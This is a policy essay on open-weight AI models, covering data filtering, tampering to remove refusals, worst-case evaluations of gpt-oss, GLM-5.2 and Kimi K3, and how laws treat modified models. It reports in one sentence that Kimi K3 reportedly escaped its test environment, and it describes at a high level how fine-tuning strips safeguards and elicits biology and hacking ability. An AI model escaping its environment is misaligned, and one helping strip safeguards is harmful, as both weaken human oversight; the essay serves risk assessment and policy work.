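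In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning would restore Evo 2's missing ability. One measure was the correlation between the model's predictions about mutations in human viruses and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. Fine-tuning took less than 30 hours on one H100 chip and raised the average from 0.034 to 0.164, which greatly narrowed the gap with a model trained without such a filter. Recovery was much weaker for viruses only distantly related to those in the fine-tuning data.

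Without changing Evo 2's weights, the researchers got a correlation of 0.159 from its internal activity. The model had apparently already learned something relevant to human viruses from the DNA of other organisms, although its ordinary predictions barely showed it. Leaving out a subject's data therefore does not guarantee that a model learns nothing about it.

Wei and colleagues caution that these correlations are modest and that their results do not show a real-world threat. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much the filter had limited the model's capabilities.

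Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely unchanged. But larger filtered models still learned more about viruses than smaller ones. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models' did.

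Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, an omission Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable because most relevant protein sequences are public.

The argument for filtering is much weaker when the missing data is public, because the model's owner can train the model on it. Filtering should protect better when the missing material is secret, scattered or hard for a non-expert to recognise. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. Their results give some support for controlling data, because models trained without particular virus families did not readily make up for the gap by learning from other families.

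### Programming and other skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has been less successful with general tendencies, such as producing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model can learn those tendencies from all kinds of text, and it doesn't need specialist facts to act on them. Some models trained on data without toxic text were easier to manipulate through their prompts than models trained on unfiltered data.

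Programming falls between these cases. It requires much specific knowledge, but that knowledge is spread across ordinary code, manuals and discussions that a developer wants the model to learn from. The same material can teach someone to repair a security flaw or to exploit it. Casper and colleagues therefore leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive work. They also ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from data that a filter correctly judges harmless.

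In the closest experiment, Roland and colleagues removed Lisp and cybersecurity. Their success with Lisp shows that a developer can withhold one uncommon programming language, but the model still trained on many others. For cybersecurity, they used research papers and measured how well the models predicted such text, not whether the models could find or exploit a flaw. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate wanted and unwanted abilities cleanly when the two overlap substantially.

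Filtering is likely to be much less effective for hacking than for virology. A model that can read, write and debug complicated software already has most of what it needs to learn hacking, and a developer can't remove those coding skills without ruining the product for programmers.

### Larger models

Before any retraining, filtering has more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models with up to 1.8 billion weights, Maiwald and colleagues in models with up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues in models with up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject and so lose more when a subject is filtered out.

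It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to retrain. As a share of the original training, Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less text to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues' larger models needed more. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the largest model needed fewer tokens than the smallest after document filtering (100,000 versus 130,000), but more after suppression during training (2.09 million versus 390,000).

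All these models are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and a filter that is good enough for a small model may not be for a large one. Larger models can often learn more from fewer examples, so the documents a filter misses could matter more. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

A test found the filter for gpt-oss ineffective, but that result doesn't settle whether a capability that was never learned is harder to restore. Developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a filter failed because the model was large or because the filter was poor.

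## How do developers test what a modified model could do?

Testing what a capable adversary could turn a released model into is more useful than counting how often the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal counts are weak evidence of what a hostile owner could do with the weights, since none of the 21 models in TamperBench withstood every kind of tampering.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained the model as an attacker might and measured what it could then do. AISI calls this kind of testing "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which reports the OpenAI test, notes that developers of other recent open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from refusal rates instead.

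### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Research on tamper resistance usually assumes a much weaker attacker. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used in its own estimate, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, nearly a quarter of the amount used in gpt-oss-120b's original training.

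OpenAI's policy on severe risks covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The researchers tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the company's "High" threshold for it, and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it in each subject with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes successful approaches more likely. The biology version learned to search the web as it worked, while the cybersecurity version practised on puzzles from hacking competitions.

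In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The researchers relied mostly on proxy tests, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For one test, scientists with PhDs wrote questions about 52 procedures they had used themselves. These procedures did not appear online, so a model could not look up the answers.

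The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. A developer who tested only the released model would have missed this ability. But the retrained model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

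The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss generally scored below o3, beating it by one point on one test and doing worse on the rest. On four external tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The retrained model scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well as every version of gpt-oss. None of the models could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

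The study also included the test in which gpt-oss's data filtering proved ineffective. OpenAI had cut several biology-related collections in the training text by about half. It had not done this for o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general abilities. Yet the two models did about equally well on biology once the researchers had removed their refusals. This is unsurprising, since a model can often learn the same fact from the half that remains. The comparison is weak evidence about stricter filtering, such as the kind O'Brien and colleagues used.

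### Judging a release by what it adds

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often only slightly. When gpt-oss had neither retraining nor web access, at least one rival matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests. The researchers did not retrain the rivals, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

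OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model. It also considered other evidence, such as the available safeguards and the ways someone might misuse the model.

This reasoning relies on marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to that of the models already available. The best argument for judging releases this way is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers already have an equally capable one. Suppose anyone can download a model that answers 60 percent of a set of dangerous questions, and nobody can recall it. A second model that also answers 60 percent would give an attacker almost nothing new, but withholding it would deprive honest users of its benefits.

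The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose the danger becomes serious at a score of 75, the best open model scores 60, and each new release adds 3 points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the fifth release reaches 75. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute standard, and gpt-oss passed both that test and the comparison with existing open models. But an absolute threshold is hard to maintain once one developer has released a model above it, because the next developer can again argue that its model adds little.

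Test scores can also miss part of what a release adds. The gpt-oss-120b model fits on a single large chip, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion weights, needs several. Even if the two had the same score, gpt-oss would give more people that ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how easy each model is to run or fine-tune. Size is also becoming less of an obstacle. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and runs on Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

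### What other developers and governments have tested

The Chinese company Z.ai reported no test results for hacking ability or safeguards when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI therefore tested both. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026.

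GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on a browser component. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The wording of the requests may explain much of the difference in refusal rates.

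CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The missing test matters more for biology than for hacking, because GLM-5.2 still refused some of the biology questions. CAISI also graded the biology answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the results don't measure the model's knowledge of biology.

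That gap matters more than it would have in 2025. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. GLM-5.2 may not match GPT-5.2 in biology, but the reassuring result for gpt-oss may not hold for newer open models.

Governments published test results for the next leading open model, Kimi K3, before its weights came out. The Chinese company Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest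 American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

| Model | Tester | When | Refusals removed for the test | Extra training for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Before release | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | After release | No | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | After release | No | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Before the weights came out | None reported | None reported |

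The government tests therefore describe the models well as released, but they don't show what capabilities a well-funded attacker could add through training. Removing refusals would have changed the hacking results little, because the models rarely refused those tasks.

Recent announcements from American companies have focused on how useful their models are. When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it reported benchmarks for coding, science and professional work. None of these measures what a hostile owner could modify the model to do. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta has released Muse Spark Open but wants to keep its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

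### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how much a new release could add and how long defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap using an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

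On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows each day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models may be further behind the best existing models.

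The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. The two used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

Estimates of how far the same model trails the frontier can differ by months depending on the tests used. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro about five months behind on short hacking tasks. CAISI put it about eight months behind across a broader set of subjects, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

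Public tests may overstate what open models can do. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Amazon reports a sharper contrast between Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. They scored 77.9 and 75.2 on a public coding test, but 13.1 and 72.6 on Amazon's private set of very long tasks. Amazon competes with Moonshot and has invested heavily in Anthropic, so its private results warrant some caution. Still, developers can tune a model for a public test far more easily than for one they have never seen.

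If the gap between open and closed models looks smaller than it is, the marginal risk of releasing a more capable open model will look smaller too. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that advances in open models had settled the debate about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. This was premature, because in a report published less than two weeks later, CAISI gave the open model GLM-5.2 a score of 21 on a test of developing attacks, compared with 57 for Mythos Preview. An open model as capable as Mythos would have added a great deal to what open models could already do.

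However, a model can be months behind and still be dangerous. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the results are only lower bounds

Someone who tests a modified model tries a few ways of improving it and reports the best score. An attacker may find a better way, so:

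best score among methods tried ≤ best score among all possible methods

The right-hand side includes methods that nobody has invented yet. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited and their supporting software was simple. AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it did not try to get their best performance.

Moonshot's own models show how much additional training can improve a model. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional training. K3.1 Pro achieved a score that no public model had reached when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Few attackers have Moonshot's staff or computers, but a test of Kimi K3 in July could not have measured what the model would be able to do after Moonshot had trained it further by October.

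An owner can also get more out of a model without changing its weights by letting it work longer. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, initially succeeded on half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a larger computing budget, it succeeded on half of the tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours. Some of the increase may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, but an attacker could also retry.

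Repeated attempts can turn an unreliable ability into a useful one. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true chance of success were 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten more independent attempts would be 65 percent. One success is too few to estimate the true chance well. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the same network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

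Repeated attempts help most when failure has no consequences, such as when an attacker searches public code for flaws. On a real network, each failed attempt risks alerting the defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional-level hacking puzzles, which would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

These results are lower bounds on proxy-test scores, not on harm, and extra training that closely resembles a test can widen the gap between scores and harm. OpenAI's researchers had more skill and better equipment than most attackers, so their result was probably close to the most that an ordinary attacker could have achieved with gpt-oss in August 2025.

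That becomes less true as training methods, supporting software and chips improve, because the released weights stay available. If OpenAI repeated its test on gpt-oss with 2026 tools, the model might score higher than it did before its release.

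## What should "cannot exceed" mean for released weights?

Anyone can calculate an A100's maximum speed from Nvidia's specifications, so export law can specify what that chip cannot exceed. Nobody can calculate a similar maximum for what gpt-oss-120b could do. A developer who says that a released model "cannot exceed" some level of dangerous ability might mean the model as it stands, after a hobbyist has worked on it, or after a well-funded laboratory has. The same weights can be well below the level on one reading and far above it on another.

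### Where the comparison with chips holds

| | Chips | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Each unit takes materials and factory time | Almost nothing |
| Spread of one success | A software bypass spreads; a physical change has to be repeated on each chip | Every kind of change spreads as a file |
| Patching and recall | The maker can offer new drivers and fix later units | The developer can publish a new version but cannot change existing copies |
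| Theoretical maximum | Follows from the design | No useful calculation exists |
| Adding a missing ability | The owner cannot add circuits but can buy more chips | The owner can add it by further training |

The largest practical difference between chips and weights is that weights can be copied. The January 2026 US rule on the H200 limits the total computing performance a maker may export, which works because someone has to make and ship every chip. A similar limit on copies of a model would be meaningless. gpt-oss-120b takes about an hour and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection, and the sender still has the original. Closing the download page may not help much either. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released a model through BitTorrent, where users pass a file directly to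 one another and no single party controls it.

The comparison holds best for limits that software enforces. NiceHash's mining program and a published model without refusals both let one skilled person do the work for everyone else. The comparison is much weaker for physical limits. Someone who got past a blown fuse in one Intel processor would have to start again on the next. Model weights have nothing like a fuse, so even a change that took months of retraining can be shared as easily as a new driver.

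Chip makers keep some influence over chips they have sold, because owners want later drivers for reasons unrelated to the capability limits. A model developer can hope that users will switch to a better model, but someone who wants an old model because it doesn't refuse requests has no reason to switch.

Regulators have some control over the largest models through the hardware needed to run them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity. Most people would have to rent that equipment, and a government can regulate the companies that rent it out.

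The comparison fails almost completely for a theoretical maximum. A chip's arithmetic units and clock speed set the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. A model's file size limits how much information it can hold, but this limit is far too loose to rule out any dangerous knowledge, since a 61-gibibyte file has room for the text of about 65,000 long novels. A useful maximum would need a theory that predicts a model's abilities from its design and training data, and Casper and colleagues say that such a theory "remains elusive".

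Even a good theory of the released model would leave out what its owner might add. If a buyer adds more chips, export law can count their total processing performance. But an owner who trains a model further uses data and computing that the original developer knows nothing about. A capability claim about weights therefore needs to include an assumption about who holds them and what resources that person has.

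### Four possible meanings

Suppose a developer picks a test of some dangerous ability and a score on it, T, that the model should not exceed. The promise could have any of these meanings:

- **As released:** the model scores no higher than T in ordinary use.
- **Best use:** it scores no higher than T with the best prompts and tools, but with its weights unchanged.
- **Budget:** it scores no higher than T after someone has spent up to a stated amount, B, on modifying it.
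- **Rebuilding:** getting the model above T costs about as much as building the ability without it.

The as-released meaning is the easiest to test, and most honest users will run the model in that form. It also covers unintended harm. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites cybersecurity researchers who say that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. An owner's copy could misbehave similarly even if nobody had removed a safeguard.

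A limit in this sense offers very little protection against deliberate misuse. The released gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats only because it refused to answer them.

The best-use meaning allows carefully written requests, web searches, supplied documents and repeated attempts. People can do all of this without knowing how to train a model, so it fairly describes what most malicious users could achieve alone, but they can also use modified models that other people publish. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering raised the biosecurity scores of most unlearned models much further than any text-only attack did.

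If "cannot exceed" means "cannot exceed within a stated budget", a developer can test the claim before release, and an outsider can disprove it by breaking the limit on a smaller budget. The developer can also honestly claim partial protection, as a safe maker does with a burglary rating.

Choosing B is the hard part. As with the mining limiter, B should reflect the best-equipped person who might share the result, not the typical attacker. Suppose 1,000 people want a dangerous version of a model, and 999 of them can spend $500 each while one can spend $50,000. A safeguard that withstands attacks costing up to $10,000 stops the 999 only until the other person uploads a modified model.

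Money is also an incomplete measure, since the computing needed to reverse data filtering can be cheap while finding suitable text takes expertise.

Defining "cannot exceed" by the cost of rebuilding an ability avoids having to guess anyone's budget. If restoring the ability costs as much as creating it independently, anyone who can afford to restore it could have created it without the model, so the release hasn't helped them get it.

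Hardly any useful model could meet this standard if "building" means starting from nothing. Most of the cost of creating a virology assistant goes into teaching it language, general science and reasoning, which are what honest users want from an open model. Even Glarou and Jaggi's best protection fell far short. To get close, a developer would have to remove so much that little of the model would be worth releasing.

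Researchers often use an easier standard, which compares the released model with one that has the same general abilities but never learned the subject. Lee and colleagues came close to meeting it in small experiments by distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one. A model that meets this standard retains little of the subject. But even a model that never learned the subject may be cheap to train in it, so a buyer could still add the ability easily.

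A regulator could instead compare the cost of restoring the capability with the cost of the cheapest alternative an attacker already has, which might be another open model. This applies the marginal-risk argument, and each poorly protected release would lower the standard for the next one.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model and says it cannot exceed 60 on a 100-question test of a dangerous ability. The model scores 20 as released, mostly because it refuses to answer, and 45 with the best prompts and tools. Without these weights, building a model that scores above 60 would cost $2 million. Modifying the released model to score above 60 would cost as little as $2,000.

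| Budget for modification | Best score | General ability kept | As released | Best use | Budget | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 45 | 100% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $100 | 50 | 99% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $1,000 | 58 | 97% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| $10,000 | 66 | 94% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| $100,000 | 73 | 91% | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The as-released and best-use results don't change from row to row, because neither meaning allows modification. The model fails the rebuilding test in every row, because $2,000 is only 0.1 percent of $2 million. Only the budget result varies, so a developer's claim that "the model passed" is incomplete without the budget.

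Suppose a much better safeguard raises the cost of the cheapest successful modification from $2,000 to $150,000. The model would pass the budget test in every row of the table but fail the rebuilding test, because restoring the capability would cost just 7.5 percent as much as starting from scratch. That failure would matter if someone with $150,000 wanted to break the limit and share the result.

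The pass at $1,000 is also less certain than it looks. If the 100 questions are a sample of the many the developer could have asked, a score of 58 has a standard error of about 5 points, so the model's true level could easily be above 60. To be about 95 percent confident that it was below 60, the developer would need a score of 51 or lower. A longer test of 1,000 questions would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points.

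The answer also changes over time. If better methods and cheaper chips halved the restoration cost each year, the $2,000 modification would cost $1,000 a year later. The unchanged weights would then fail at a budget they had passed at release.

### What a usable claim has to name

A developer could defensibly say of this model: "In December 2026, our testers used public data and up to $1,000 of computing per attempt, and found no version that scored above 60 on this test while keeping at least 90 percent of the model's general ability." This is a much weaker claim than "cannot exceed", but other people can check it.

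A "cannot exceed" claim has to name both the capability and the test, because the two are easily confused. "Hacking" could mean solving a competition puzzle, finding a new flaw or completing an attack on a defended network, and a model may be good at one and bad at the others. If the test is a proxy, the developer should also explain how the score relates to the real danger.

A budget should cover data, skill, time and the number of attempts as well as computing. An ordinary attacker with the same money might do worse than testers who had expert advice or private data, while a patient attacker might do better than testers who had only a week.

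The claim should also state how much general ability the modified model kept. A fixed cut-off, such as Hossain and colleagues' 10 percent rule, can hide a real danger, so it would be better to publish the highest score with and without the cut-off.

Finally, readers can use a date to work out which methods and prices the testers had available. Developers can only use a later test of released weights to warn people, so they need to leave some margin at the start.

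### How the law treats modified models

The definition of a dual-use foundation model in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came close to the budget meaning. It included a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at seriously dangerous tasks. A model qualified even if its developer supplied safeguards meant to prevent such use. NTIA took many of its definitions from the order.

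This definition is AI policy's closest equivalent to the "programmable to have" wording that export law once applied to chips. It depended on what a product could become, although "easily" didn't specify a budget for modifying it. The definition also applied only to models with at least tens of billions of weights, so it would have excluded a dangerous model with 8 billion. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

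#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Someone who makes a "significant change" to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk may become the provider of a separate model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when a modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute".

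For gpt-oss-120b, one-third of the original training is about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Someone with the $1 million budget assumed in OpenAI's worst-case study could therefore spend it all on making the model more dangerous while staying under the one-third threshold. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that budget.

The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies. Without it, a firm that adapted a model to answer customers' questions might have to take on the duties of a company that trains models. But the threshold is a poor safety test, because the amount of computing someone uses is a weak guide to the ability they restore. The underlying phrase, "significant change", would be a better test if regulators applied it case by case to dangerous abilities.

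The original developer has more to do. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out practices that developers of the most advanced models can adopt to show they comply with the Act. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* lists two of the chapter's example safeguards. One is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, which mainly helps with the as-released meaning. The other is to phase in access, starting with registered users of a hosted version and widening access if monitoring goes well.

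Phased access suits open weights better because it delays releasing them, which nobody can reverse. However, monitoring a hosted model shows how customers try to use it but not what someone could do by retraining it. Özcan and colleagues say the code accepts that developers will struggle to monitor open models after release, and so concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to later users.

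The code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, all of which have released major open models. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way if it applies to them.

#### The US bills

Three bills in Congress would regulate the most powerful models, but none had become law by early December 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to addressing released weights directly. Its July text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to publish information before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. A company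 that released the weights of a model it had previously only hosted could therefore not rely on what it had already published.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's actions will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of incident. Thousands of modified models are already in circulation, so it is foreseeable that someone will remove a new model's refusals. Under this wording, an assessment that considered only the model as released would be hard to defend, although the bill doesn't specify a budget for modification.

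It also limits one use of the marginal-risk argument. A developer can leave out information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if it comes "from a source other than a foundation model", so another company's careless model release would not qualify. The developer might still have some room to argue that help from an existing open model is publicly available, because the part on weapons covers only "assistance that is not publicly available".

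The bill's weakness for open models is its threshold of 10^26 training operations. Even if gpt-oss-120b's training had run entirely at the H100's theoretical maximum for 8-bit arithmetic, it would have used about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. The developer's later fine-tuning also counts, but it would rarely make up the difference. Most of the duties also apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor.

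The advocacy group ARI objected that the July version of Trahan's bill let the developer decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model by weighing its benefits against its risks. ARI did credit the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

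Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would do the testing. Approval before release suits open weights, but its effect would depend on whether the testers examine only the version the developer submits or also try to modify it.

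Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

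The discussion draft would also let the government require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", as Hashim and colleagues quote it. This is the closest any of the bills comes to a "cannot exceed" rule. A developer could obey such a bound with models on its own servers, but it cannot control how fast other people improve a model it has released. Similarly, an emergency order could probably make American platforms take the weights down, but it could not delete private copies.

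The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover a model that breaks into another company's system by mistake. It may not apply if a criminal retrains a model and uses it to attack a hospital, because that attack is intended. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and developers could release several more generations of open models in that time.

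The Trump administration has taken a different approach. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the administration's plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models would leave out open models.

#### China

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. As described, the controls depend on where a technology goes and whether it is already public, so they would mostly not cover a modified copy of a published model.

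Webster argued in August that China's government had not settled how to balance openness against security. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster expects officials to restrict open releases only if the risks they can't reduce come to outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Even then, they might require filtered training data or stronger refusals before resorting to a ban. The evidence on tampering suggests that stronger refusals would be a poor substitute for a ban.

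### Who should bear the burden?

Some people think release should depend on what a model could do in the worst case. Özcan and colleagues say developers should release a model's weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", with stricter conditions for more capable models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also proposes tiered conditions. Their main reason is that a mistaken release can't be undone, while a mistaken delay loses some months of benefits.

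A "cannot exceed" rule could be far stricter than its supporters intend. Every model in TamperBench lost its refusals to some form of tampering, so requiring safeguards to survive modification would ban nearly all open releases. Requiring the modified model to stay below a dangerous level of capability would allow more of them. For example, gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold even after retraining. It is therefore more reasonable to test what a model can do after modification than whether its safeguards last.

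MacCarthy would require safety reviews for open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. Critics reply that testing is pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. He answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or by training another model on their outputs, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. He is right about accidents and everyday misuse. But for determined attackers, his comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, because the host of a closed model can still cut off a customer.

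The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy responds that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, and that US law can reach both. Forcing a model off these services would make it much less attractive to ordinary users. This argument is persuasive for models that need a data centre, but less so for small ones, which a few people can pass around privately. MacCarthy also accepts that reaching foreign companies and facilities would require international cooperation, particularly with China.

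Others would focus on the people who modify or misuse models. Webster notes that a threat depends on the user's skill and resources as well as on the model, which supports this approach. A law aimed at misuse lets hospitals, researchers and small companies keep their access and punishes only those who do harm. But investigators often can't see what happens on a private machine, and prosecution comes after the damage. Licence terms have not been a reliable alternative. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

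Rules for people who modify models might work better if they targeted those who publish dangerous versions, since publishers need an audience. Taking the most capable of these versions off Hugging Face would make them harder to find for people who can't make their own, though it would not stop an expert. Such a rule would need exceptions for security researchers.

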